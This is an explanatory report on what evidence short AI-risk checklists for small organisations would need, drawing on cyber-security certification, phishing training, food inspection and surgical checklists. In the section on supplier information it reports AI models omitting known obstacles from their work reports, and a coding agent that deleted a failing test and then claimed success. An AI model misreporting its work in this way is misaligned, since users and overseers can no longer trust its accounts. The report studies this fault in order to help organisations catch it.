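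Differences between the firms that choose certification and those that don't would have to be extreme to explain the whole 92% difference in claims. Even if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, the careless firms would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often. So the controls probably prevent some attacks, but we can't tell from the figure how many. We also can't separate the benefit of the controls from the benefit of the certificate, since a careful firm may have all five controls without applying for certification.

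Security incidents can also lead organisations to adopt controls. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* found that organisations were more likely to improve their use of the five controls after an incident that did tangible damage. This could make the controls look less effective than they are, because firms that are attacked often may be more likely to adopt them.

The policy limits what the claims can reveal. CyberSmart's *Insurance Cover* lists a limit of £25,000 and excludes money stolen electronically or through cyber fraud, so a firm that pays a fake invoice may have nothing to claim for. The free insurance is only for organisations with a turnover below £20 million. Because it comes with the certificate, some firms may forget they have it.

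The government has no better data to check the figure against. Narayan (2025), a DSIT minister, told Parliament in December that the department knows which organisations have a certificate but not whether they reported an incident in the past year.

A trial could settle much of this. In November 2026 the government introduced a 75% discount for small and medium-sized firms, and DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) adds that some suppliers of large companies can get certified free. If more firms wanted free places than the scheme could offer, officials could allocate them by lottery and compare incidents among winners and losers a year later. If four in 100 firms normally had a serious incident in a year and certification halved that, a trial with about 1,140 firms in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.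 It would need more firms if many winners never completed the certificate or many losers paid for their own.

### What evidence an AI list would need

Cyber Essentials performed well in the Lancaster study because many flaws had the same remedy. The NCSC's recent incident data also suggest that attackers rely on a few methods. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Each of these broad categories can contain several problems, but they give anyone writing a short list of rules somewhere to start.

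A short list for AI could work for the same reason if a few causes, such as staff pasting in client data or sending unchecked answers, led to most of the harm at small organisations. Nobody has shown that they do. The Lancaster researchers could sample from a catalogue of more than 10,000 known flaws, but there is no comparable record of what goes wrong when schools, charities and shops use AI. News reports would be a poor substitute because they cover the lawyer who cites invented cases but usually not the client who misses a benefit deadline.

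Researchers could build a record by recruiting a few hundred small organisations and checking a random sample of their AI systems' work each month, along with any incidents that staff report. For every failure, two people would independently judge which controls would have stopped it, partly stopped it or missed it. The useful result would be how much each control adds to the ones before it. These invented results for 200 failures show two possibilities:

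| Controls on the list | Failures stopped if causes are concentrated | Failures stopped if causes are scattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 15 |
| 2 | 130 | 30 |
| 3 | 150 | 45 |
| 4 | 156 | 60 |
| 5 | 160 | 75 |

In the first case, three controls stop 75% of the failures and the next two add little. In the second, even five controls stop fewer than 40%, so a single short list would not prevent most failures. The answer might also differ between organisations that only use a chatbot for drafting and those that have connected AI to their email and records.

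The researchers should choose the controls using one set of failures and test them on another, since a list will always look good on the cases used to choose it. They should also weight each failure by the harm it caused; the Lancaster headline figures are not weighted this way.

This would still assume that people use the controls properly, so the last step would be a trial in which some organisations get the list now and others get it later. For common errors, the trial could be smaller than the one for Cyber Essentials, because researchers can check an AI system's replies directly instead of waiting for an attack. At the housing charity, checking cuts wrong deadlines from 2% of drafts to 0.5% of the replies sent. Detecting that difference would take about 860 replies per group, or somewhat more because replies from the same organisation tend to have similar faults. Prompt injection and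 other rare harms would be much harder to study this way, and would probably need incident records from thousands of organisations.

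## Relying on the supplier

In the Lancaster study of Cyber Essentials, most of the flaws that the scheme's controls partly stopped stayed open because the supplier had not yet released a fix. A small firm that uses AI depends on its suppliers for information as well as fixes, since it can't examine the model itself. Simplified guides therefore tell the firm to ask the supplier.

Telling readers to "check with your vendor" takes one line, while instructions for testing a language model would take many pages and need a reader with the skill to follow them. The Australian and New Zealand checklist relies heavily on this advice, while Australia's short national guidance leaves supply-chain responsibility to its "Next steps". The advice works only if the vendor has the information and will share it, and if the owner can tell whether the answer is true.

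### From developer to vendor to deployer

A small firm often buys AI through a chain. A developer such as OpenAI trains the model, a software vendor builds a product around it, and the deployer uses the product. Suppose the housing charity from the earlier examples rents its assistant from a case-management software vendor, which pays a developer for the model. The charity, the vendor and the developer each know things that the others need.

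| | What it knows | What it might pass on | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, test results, known faults | A system card (its report on the model's tests, abilities, risks and known faults), technical documentation | Which products use the model, and for what |
| Vendor | Its own instructions to the model, what the product can read and do, complaints from customers | Contract terms, privacy policy, help pages | How the developer trained the model, and what customers do with its answers |
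| Charity | Its clients, its checks, the cost of a wrong date | Complaints about errors it notices | Which model the product uses, and that model's faults |

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) divides the chain more finely, so that people without much AI expertise can work out "who to ask". It groups suppliers under four components (data, models, programs and infrastructure), each with several roles, such as the creator of a dataset or the host of a model. A company can have many roles and can share a role with other companies.

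The main example is an imaginary tool that summarises meetings. Its "ingredients" are the underlying model, any extra training for a particular field, the information it retrieves, the instructions it receives and the software people use to reach it. If the summary of a doctor's appointment includes an invented test result, the cause might be a model without suitable safeguards, or training data that included outdated textbooks or medical fiction. The doctor can't tell which from reading the summary.

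Sheh and Geappen also warn that risks from different AI suppliers can interact in ways that are hard to deduce. A vendor could therefore collect accurate answers from all its suppliers and still have to test its finished product to find out how it behaves.

Sometimes the deployer doesn't realise there is anyone to ask. In another of their examples, a tablet update adds AI-enhanced predictive text to the keyboard staff use for patient records. A clinic that questions vendors only when it buys something new would miss this.

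Information also needs to go back up the supply chain, because only the charity can discover that a client lost a payment over a false deadline. Food manufacturers make this possible by recording the batch number of each ingredient. When one of them finds contamination, it can alert the supplier, who can warn everyone else with the same batch. The charity could report the date and text of a false answer, but the vendor would also need to know which version of the model produced it.

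### What a small firm can verify

According to DSIT, respondents to the British consultation on AI Management Essentials said that buyers of ready-made AI often can't see the vendor's internal processes or training data, which makes it hard to answer questions about bias, the origin of data and due diligence. Respondents also thought the government would need some form of audit to check the answers if it required its own AI suppliers to complete the questionnaire. A small business such as a florist has no auditors to check what its suppliers say.

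Sheh and Geappen similarly argue that end-users tend to be the most exposed to risk and liability, despite being the least informed and the least able to control it. The two base this on what happened in other industries before those industries had rigorous supply-chain rules. Neither they nor DSIT measured how often small firms ask vendors about risk or what answers the firms get, so the evidence shows that buyers have this problem, but not how many do.

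Longer guidance doesn't necessarily solve the problem of relying on a supplier. Sheh and Geappen point out that NIST's AI framework is mainly about one organisation using one system, and mentions supply chains only in passing. They also compare the documents that developers already produce to food labels. A model card, which describes a model's performance and intended uses, is like a nutrition label, and a bill of materials, which records things like datasets and licences, is like a list of ingredients.

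A small firm would probably get more use from a label like "nut-free facility", which makes one claim that matters to the buyer and is independently certified. An ISO 27001 certificate comes fairly close for information security, but a vendor that manages its security well can still sell an assistant that makes up dates.

The checklist item "I have verified that the AI vendor is committed to security" doesn't give a small firm's owner a specific claim to check. Almost any vendor will say it is committed, and the owner can't inspect its intentions. The table below replaces this and other broad items with narrower ones that a small firm could check.

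| Broad question | Narrower question | What the owner can look at |
|---|---|---|
| Is the vendor committed to security? | Does a current security certificate cover this product? | The certificate's scope, its expiry date and who issued it |
| Does the vendor protect our data? | Is training on our data switched off for every account? | The settings, or the contract if there is no setting |
| Does the vendor handle incidents well? | Whom do we contact, and how soon must they reply? | The contract, and the response to a test message |
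| Is the model reliable? | Which model does the product use, and what faults has its developer reported? | The vendor's written answer and the developer's system card |
| Does the assistant report its own problems? | Does it mention a missing file? | Its reply when staff ask it to summarise three letters but attach only two |

Answers to the narrower questions still leave some doubt. A switch on a settings page doesn't prove what happens to the data on the vendor's computers, and a certificate shows only that an assessor was satisfied at the time. But an owner can at least check whether a certificate is still in force, which they can't do with a commitment. The owner also learns something useful if the vendor can't or won't name the model behind its product.

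### How far one known fault travelled

The test with the missing letter is based on a real fault. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In two of OpenAI's tests, they failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this fault in a section called "Blocker Deception" and in its opening highlights, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through one by one in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In the highlights, OpenAI says both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

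OpenAI also told customers the result of the two tests in its product announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It added that new instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

*OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), a short Newsroom America story based on that announcement, omits the fault. It covers prices, test scores and the tighter safeguards on cybersecurity requests. It also covers the models' ability to produce slides, spreadsheets and documents, the kind of work in which an unreported missing file could do harm.

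| Document | What a reader learns about the fault |
|---|---|
| System card | Both models are more likely to leave out known obstacles |
| Product announcement | The fault appeared in two tests, and instructions in Codex reduce it |
| News story | Nothing |
| Joint small-business guide, main text | Nothing specific, but staff should check output for inaccurate, biased, unethical or irrelevant content |
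| Joint small-business guide, checklist | Nothing specific, but the owner should know how to fact-check output |

A single story can't show how the press generally covered the release, and this one links to the full announcement. The Australian and New Zealand guide came out ten months before the models and can't be expected to list every new model's faults. It matters more whether following its general advice would help an organisation catch this kind of fault.

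Fact-checking an AI assistant's answer might not reveal that part of the task is missing. Suppose a charity worker asks the assistant to look up deadlines for six clients, and the web page for one of them doesn't load. The assistant returns five correct dates and doesn't mention the sixth client. Everything in the answer is true, so the worker has to compare it with the request to notice the gap. One more line in the guide would cover this: "Check that the AI did everything you asked."

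OpenAI attributed the improvement to instructions in Codex, but it also sells the models through an API, which lets other companies build them into their own software. If the charity's vendor uses the API, it would need to test whether its product has the same fault and, if so, add similar instructions or warn its customers. If it stopped reading before the safety results, it would have no reason to do any of this.

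The fault also occurs outside laboratory tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then said the tests had been converted. The study came out before GPT-6.2 and covers programming, so 2% isn't an estimate for a charity's assistant. Unlike a programmer, who can inspect the code to see what the agent changed, a charity worker may have only the assistant's account.

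A fault that rare is hard for a small organisation to find on its own. If the charity's assistant hid an obstacle in 2% of the tasks where it met one, staff would have to give it about 150 tasks containing an obstacle for a 95% chance of catching this at least once. The test with the missing letter would reveal only a much more frequent fault. A developer can run thousands of tests, so its findings are most useful to small deployers when a fault is serious but too rare for them to find.

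### Why developers don't pass everything on

A developer can have good reasons to withhold some details. For example, a precise description of a weakness can help an attacker. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 had become worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules) and that the company had adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. Customers can act on that warning without seeing the prompts that worked. A vendor might need more detail to test its own product, which the developer could provide in confidence.

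Suppliers' safety documents are also long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has more than 70 pages, with prompt injection on page 15, hallucinations on page 19 and deceptive interactions with users on page 26. In October OpenAI also published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both with long lists of tests. Very few small businesses that use a chatbot would learn much from being sent all of this, though sending it would technically count as disclosure.

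OpenAI also publishes a shorter safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that refers readers to the full card. The overview describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is useful to someone deciding whether to upgrade, but it doesn't show how often the new model still fails, which an owner needs to know when deciding how carefully to check the output.

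Developers also can't foresee every use. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI expanded its alignment section to explain that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This caveat is fair, because OpenAI can't know how a model will handle benefit letters inside another company's product, with that company's instructions and a charity's files. The charity needs to know about the caveat, but a vendor could easily leave it out by telling customers only that the model "passed safety tests".

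Commercial reasons probably play a part too, since a list of faults doesn't help sell a product. But OpenAI reported the omitted obstacles in its own announcement, which is evidence that developers don't always hide bad results.

None of these reasons rules out a short notice such as: "If a missing file or failed search stops this assistant from finishing, it may not tell you. Compare its answer with your request before you use it." The notice doesn't help an attacker, takes a few seconds to read and applies to almost any use. The vendor is best placed to write it because it can read the system card and knows what its product does.

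Vendors would have to be selective, because notices for every result in a 70-page card would be too many to follow, as already happens with security advice. They could start with faults that might harm someone before the customer notices, such as an omitted obstacle. A slightly lower score on a legal test probably wouldn't qualify.

### Information duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act contains two duties that could improve the flow of information, but many small deployers fall outside both. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation to vendors that plan to build the model into their own systems, so that they understand what it can and can't do. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. It doesn't require the developer to give anything to the vendors' customers, and developers may still protect trade secrets.

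Article 13 covers deployers only if they use high-risk systems. The provider must give them instructions that include the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks and arrangements for human oversight. This requirement is one of the postponed high-risk rules, so it will not apply in areas such as recruitment until December 2027.

A two-person recruitment agency in the EU that buys software to rank applicants should then be entitled to those instructions. An EU housing charity whose AI assistant drafts replies about benefits would probably not be entitled to them, because the assistant doesn't decide who receives benefits. A client could still lose a payment if the assistant gets a date wrong. Even the recruitment agency might receive instructions written for specialists, which someone would have to shorten.

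### Common templates

In July 2026 NIST asked for comments on a first draft of "Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation". According to MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version of US AI documentation standards* (2026), the draft is meant to help organisations document datasets and models in a consistent, comparable way. It is part of a pilot project that aims to produce AI standards faster and involve more people in writing them.

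Consistent documents would help most when information passes from developer to vendor. If every developer used the same heading for obstacles that a model fails to mention, a vendor could compare two models in minutes, and so could someone writing a guide for charities. At present, test names can change even within one company. OpenAI's September card has a test called "Coding Deception", while its October and November cards list "Blocker Deception", and an outsider can't tell from the headings whether these measure the same thing.

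But a template for datasets and models leaves out much of what the vendor adds. The charity's risk also depends on whether the assistant can send a reply without approval, which no description of the underlying model will include. NIST also can't make companies fill in a template, and a developer that does so can write "not tested" or give a vague answer. Templates make missing information easier to spot, but somebody still has to check the answers.

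### Contracts and default settings

A contract can require information that the law doesn't. The most useful terms for the charity would require the vendor to name the model, give notice before replacing it, pass on the developer's reports of serious faults, and let the charity leave without a penalty if a change makes the product unsuitable. The charity could easily verify whether the vendor had met each term.

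Small firms rarely write such terms, since they usually buy by clicking "I agree". A council may have more bargaining power, and an association of charities could negotiate one contract for hundreds of members. The vendor must also get matching terms from the developer, because it can't promise to pass on information it has no right to receive. Any compensation the contract allows goes to the charity and doesn't automatically help the client who missed a payment.

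Safer default settings require less of the deployer than any document does. The vendor could ship the assistant with training on customer data switched off, approval required before it sends anything, and a list at the end of every answer of the files and pages it couldn't open. The charity would have these protections even if nobody there had read a guide. OpenAI's instructions in Codex similarly reduce the omissions even if users don't know about the fault.

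A default can also get in the way of legitimate work. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's tighter cybersecurity safeguards restrict some security research and testing. A charity that has to approve every message may turn approval off in a busy week, and if the vendor doesn't explain the setting, staff won't know what protection they have lost. A one-line explanation next to the switch would help, such as "The assistant can invent dates, so a person should read each reply before a client does."

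## From a ticked box to changed behaviour

A charity can keep the approval step switched on and still get no protection from it. Suppose the manager of the housing charity ticks "a human reviews the output" because the software won't send a reply until a worker clicks "approve". In a quiet week, the worker checks every benefit deadline in the assistant's drafts against the government's website. In a busy week, they only check that each reply sounds right before clicking, and the log shows the same approvals as in the quiet week.

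The tick, the action and the fall in harm can each occur without the others:

| What happens at the charity | Item ticked | Action done | Harm reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker approves every draft without checking it | Yes | No | No |
| The worker checks every date, but against last year's leaflet | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| The worker checks every date against the government's website | Yes | Yes | Yes |
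| Nobody has seen the checklist, but the worker checks dates out of habit | No | Yes | Yes |

Even a reviewer who looks carefully at an AI system's output may defer to it. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms while reviewing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but about 45% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to about 20%.

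### What phishing training changes

Many employers teach staff to spot phishing emails and then send fake ones to see who clicks, so researchers can compare what staff were taught with what they do. In the most common method, embedded training, anyone who clicks the link in a fake email sees a page of advice.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomised trial of this method among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The employer sent ten different fake emails over eight monthly rounds in 2023. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. The other four groups received either general advice or advice about the email that had fooled them, as a plain page or an interactive exercise.

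On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, or about one click avoided for every 59 emails. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake password warning, but 31% clicked on a message about holiday policy.

Few people used the training. More than half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and in only 24% did people click the button at the end to complete the training. Staff who didn't click on a fake email, about 90% in the first month, saw no training. The 1.7 points therefore measure the effect of running the programme, and the effect on someone who reads the page could be larger.

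People who had completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later than others in the interactive groups. But they chose to finish it, so they may already have been more careful. Among people shown the plain pages, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. This may also reflect who they were, since only someone who keeps clicking can complete several sessions.

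The hospital's compulsory annual security course is closer to a ticked box. In an average month, about 84% of employees were up to date with it, which would look good in a compliance report. Yet Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had taken the course and whether they clicked. The study had no group that had never taken it, so the course may have had a lasting effect that couldn't be seen in this comparison.

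An earlier trial had a worse result. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) sent fake phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months and showed a training page to a random half of those who clicked. In the half with access to the training, 801 people clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 in the other half. The researchers concluded that voluntary training of this kind did not help and might make people more susceptible. A specialist company made the page following accepted guidelines, so poor design is not an obvious explanation.

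A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), did find a small improvement. But according to Ho and colleagues, people who received only a warning about the consequences of failing another test did equally well. The improvement may therefore come mostly from reminding people of the threat rather than from the lesson itself. Lain, Jost and colleagues also interviewed 25 employees and saw signs that the training could cause misunderstandings and overconfidence.

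*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) repeated the test with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. It compared no training, lectures, and lectures with interactive exercises. Neither kind of training significantly changed how many people clicked or reported the phishing email. The click rate rose from 7% for the emails that were easiest to recognise as phishing to 15% for the hardest.

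*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied records from 17 fake-email campaigns at a university with 19,341 employees. People who clicked on one fake email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for those who didn't. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing a training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked was sent to the page, so the records can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of clicking.

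The content of the page seemed to matter, though. The increase largely disappeared after pages that appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb, and after pages that asked people to report suspicious emails. It was slightly larger after pages that marked up the warning signs in the email. This evidence is observational, but it favours telling people what to do over explaining every clue they missed.

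None of these studies measured break-ins, and a click on a fake link is only a step towards one. Ho and colleagues also didn't examine whether trained staff reported emails faster, which could protect colleagues who hadn't opened them yet. Large employers with security teams differ from a four-person charity. Checking an AI assistant's dates is also a different task, because the worker knows which fact to check and where to find it, while a phishing email is designed to hide what is wrong. A short instruction could well work better for dates, but the worker would still have to make time for it alongside the rest of the job, as staff had to for the training pages.

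### Inspection scores and illness

Food inspectors also use checklists, and outbreaks are a measure of harm. Jones, Pavlin and colleagues (2004), in *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease*, examined 167,574 Tennessee inspections from 1993 to 2000. Restaurants with a reported outbreak had about the same average score as those without one.

Two weaknesses in the scores help explain this. None of the 12 most common violations was a critical food safety hazard, so a restaurant could lose many points for faults that were unlikely to make anyone ill. Inspectors' average scores also ranged from 69 to 92 out of 100, which suggests that a restaurant's result depended partly on who inspected it. The study doesn't show that inspections are useless, because every restaurant in it was inspected. Restaurants that scored below 60 improved by an average of 16 points at the next visit.

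Later research found more value in individual items. Petran, White and Hedberg (2012) compared inspection records from Minnesota restaurants with and without outbreaks and found that some violations were more common where outbreaks had occurred. A total score can hide this, because it adds the informative items to the uninformative ones.

Displaying the results publicly may help too, but the evidence conflicts. Jin and Leslie (2003) reported that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% after Los Angeles made restaurants post grades in their windows. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with better data and found no such effect. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway, and it also fell in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. The evidence from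 New York is more promising. Firestone and Hedberg (2018) found that after the city introduced letter grades in 2010, its rate of salmonella infection fell by 5.3% a year compared with the rest of the state, though they couldn't rule out other causes.

The 2005 *E. coli* outbreak in South Wales shows what a paper check can miss. The infection made 157 people ill, most of them schoolchildren, and killed a five-year-old boy. It came from cooked meat a butcher supplied to schools. He had a written HACCP plan, but his practice differed from it, and he used the same vacuum-packing machine for raw and cooked meat. The public inquiry, chaired by the microbiologist Hugh Pennington, reported in 2009 that the butcher had also falsified records. Officials had inspected the business before the outbreak but had not stopped these practices.

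To protect the children, someone had to compare the plan with what happened in the shop. A more detailed plan would not have been enough. Pennington recommended that inspections should normally be unannounced and that inspectors should always talk to employees, who can describe what they do on an ordinary day. The housing charity could do the equivalent by asking the worker, without warning, to show how they checked the last reply.

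### The surgical checklist

Surgery has some of the best evidence on checklists, because hospitals record deaths and complications. The World Health Organization's (WHO) surgical checklist has 19 items in three groups, for use before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm details aloud, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation.

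*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same comparison for Ontario.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | 101 Ontario hospitals, 2014 |
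|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The result for deaths is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase, so the checklist may have saved some lives there. But it clearly didn't have the effect found in the first study, where deaths fell by nearly half.

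One explanation is that many Ontario hospitals adopted the checklist without using it fully. The province required them to report publicly how often they completed it, and they reported almost perfect compliance. In an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that patients benefit only when staff carry out the actions on the list, and that this takes time, training and local adaptation. The eight hospitals in the first study had local teams to introduce the checklist, and researchers collected data on what staff did.

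*Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (Levy, Senter and colleagues, 2012) makes this explanation plausible. At an American children's hospital, records showed 100% completion of the 13 items due before the first cut. Observers watched 142 operations and found that staff never carried out all 13. On average, they carried out four.

The results may also differ because Ontario's patients were already at lower risk, which left less room for improvement, and because the study covered only three months before and three months after each hospital introduced the checklist. The first study could also have overestimated the benefit, because it had no comparison hospitals and staff may have taken more care knowing that researchers were watching. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety measures, and even with the checklist, staff carried out all six for only 57% of patients, up from 34%.

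A randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals suggests that the checklist benefits patients. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced it to surgical departments in a random order and used the departments still waiting as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this could have been chance.

Following a checklist may not reduce harm. In *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (2017), Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues reported a randomised trial in 120 health facilities with more than 150,000 births. Coaches helped staff use a checklist of essential practices, such as washing their hands. After two months, observers saw staff carry out 73% of these practices, against 42% in facilities without the programme. But the combined rate of newborn deaths, maternal deaths and serious maternal complications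 was almost the same, at 15.1% with the programme and 15.3% without. Better practice may not have been enough where clinical skills or emergency care were lacking. A person reviewing AI output could be just as diligent and still miss errors if they had no reliable source to check it against.

### What Australian organisations report

The best-known figures on whether organisations act on AI principles come from a survey sponsored by Australia's National AI Centre. In Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), an average of 78% of respondents agreed with eight statements about their organisation's ethical performance, such as that its systems were safe. An average of 29% had implemented the eight practices that the research firm matched to those statements. Four of the pairs show how loose the match can be:

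| Statement about the organisation | Agreed | Matched practice | Had done it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its AI complies with privacy and security rules | 84% | Reported security weaknesses in AI systems | 31% |
| Its AI is safe and doesn't deceive people | 82% | Assessed safety risks, including technical reviews | 37% |
| People can challenge its AI's decisions | 73% | Set up ways to put things right for harmed members of the public | 30% |
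| It has processes to minimise unfair treatment | 69% | Chose suitable measures of fairness | 35% |

An organisation that has found no security weaknesses has none to report, so it can truthfully agree with the first statement without having carried out the matched practice. The fourth pair is more worrying, because it is hard to minimise unfairness without a way to measure it.

The government's summary made the result sound firmer than it was. In the press release *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption*, Husic, then the industry minister, said that 78% of businesses thought their use of AI was safe and responsible, but that they were right in only 29% of cases. The survey compared the average answers to two sets of questions, without inspecting any AI systems or checking whether the businesses were right.

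Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) compared more specific claims with practices. The widest gap, 35 points, was in human oversight. Of 418 respondents, 58% were highly confident that their organisation had effective ways for people to control or intervene in its AI, but only 23% had introduced specific oversight measures that reflected how autonomous the system was. However, 37% had introduced mechanisms for human intervention in AI decisions, which is closer to what the confidence question covers. Using that practice instead would narrow the gap to 21 points.

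Adopting a standard didn't guarantee responsible practice either. In the same survey, 94% of organisations said they had some AI standard or guideline in place, yet the average score for responsible practices was 43 out of 100. The most common practice was documenting how an AI system was developed, which 49% did. Only 24% required training for the people who develop or deploy AI. About two thirds used systems from outside vendors, but only 21% had assessed a vendor's claims about performance.

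Both sides of these comparisons are self-reported, so an organisation whose reviewer approves everything could still report that it has implemented human oversight. The respondents came from an online panel of people who make decisions about AI in organisations with at least 20 employees, which excludes most of the florists, village charities and small agencies that simplified guidance is for. Organisations with 20 to 99 employees scored 40 on average and those with at least 1,000 scored 47, so those with fewer than 20 may well score lower still.

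Confidence also seems to depend on who answers. For Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, nearly 250 organisations assessed themselves with an online version of the index. They scored 44, almost the same as the panel, but rated their ability to use AI responsibly at only 5.9 out of 10, whereas the panel had rated its ability to build responsible AI at 7.4. The questions differ slightly, and organisations that seek out an assessment may already suspect they have a problem. Their practices showed a familiar imbalance, with 53% having engaged their leaders on responsible AI but only 17% having oversight measures suited to autonomous systems.

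### AI checklists and disclosure rules in use

Early research on AI ethics checklists looked at what practitioners would use. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The participants thought a checklist could turn occasional individual efforts into a regular process and help employees raise concerns. They also worried that it would become a box-ticking exercise if it didn't fit their normal work or if managers rewarded only speed. The researchers did not test whether the checklist made any product fairer.

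For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 30 machine-learning practitioners to build a model and describe their decisions. Software for measuring fairness helped some of them notice problems, but it could also narrow their attention to what it measured. The exercise had no real customers, so it couldn't show an effect on harm.

New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Because the law gives employers so much freedom to decide whether it covers them, the researchers couldn't tell which of the other employers were breaking it.

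Since February 2025, Australian government bodies have had to publish statements about their use of AI. According to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), many departments and agencies failed to make theirs easy to find or informative. Checking only whether each agency had published a statement would miss both problems.

### The conditions that made checklists work

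The successful programmes gave people more than a list. Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) studied American veterans' hospitals that trained surgical teams to hold checklist-guided briefings before and after operations and to speak up about problems. Annual surgical deaths fell by 18% in the 74 hospitals that had received the training and by 7% in 34 still waiting for it. The hospitals were not trained in random order, so other differences between them may have contributed.

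A programme in Michigan's intensive care units combined a short list of practices with changes that made them easier to follow. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes five practices with good evidence behind them, such as cleaning the skin with a particular disinfectant. Hospitals put the supplies on one cart, nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, and staff regularly saw their own infection rates. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. Infections also fell when England tried a similar programme, but they fell even in units that had not yet started it, so a wider trend may explain part of such improvements.

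The Michigan list suited a problem with a few known causes and effective remedies. Many AI failures lack these, but some come close, including the charity's false dates. The charity could copy most of the Michigan design cheaply:

| In the intensive care unit | At the housing charity |
|---|---|
| A few practices that prevent infection | Compare each date with the government's website |
| All the supplies on one cart | The software opens the right page beside the draft |
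| A nurse can stop the procedure | Any worker can hold back a reply without asking the manager |
| Staff see their infection rate | Staff see how many false dates they caught and how many got through |

The second row probably matters most in a busy week, because it saves the worker a search for every reply. Ho and colleagues similarly expect technical protections against phishing to give better value than training. One of their examples is a password manager that fills in a password only on the correct site.

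The last row needs a way to find the errors the worker missed. The manager could put five drafts with false dates into the queue over a month and make sure the software can't send them. A worker who normally catches three false dates in four would miss all five only about once in 1,000 months, so five approvals would almost certainly mean the worker wasn't checking properly. The manager would learn much less if the worker caught three or four.

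Planted errors may cause stress, as some research has found phishing tests do, and a worker who expects a trap may resent the manager instead of trusting the process. The manager should tell staff that the tests will happen and first use the results to change the work, for example by giving the reviewer fewer drafts per hour. The tests measure only whether someone catches false dates, so to find out whether clients are better off, the manager would have to recheck some of the replies that were sent, using a source that the first reviewer didn't choose.

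## Keeping a short guide up to date

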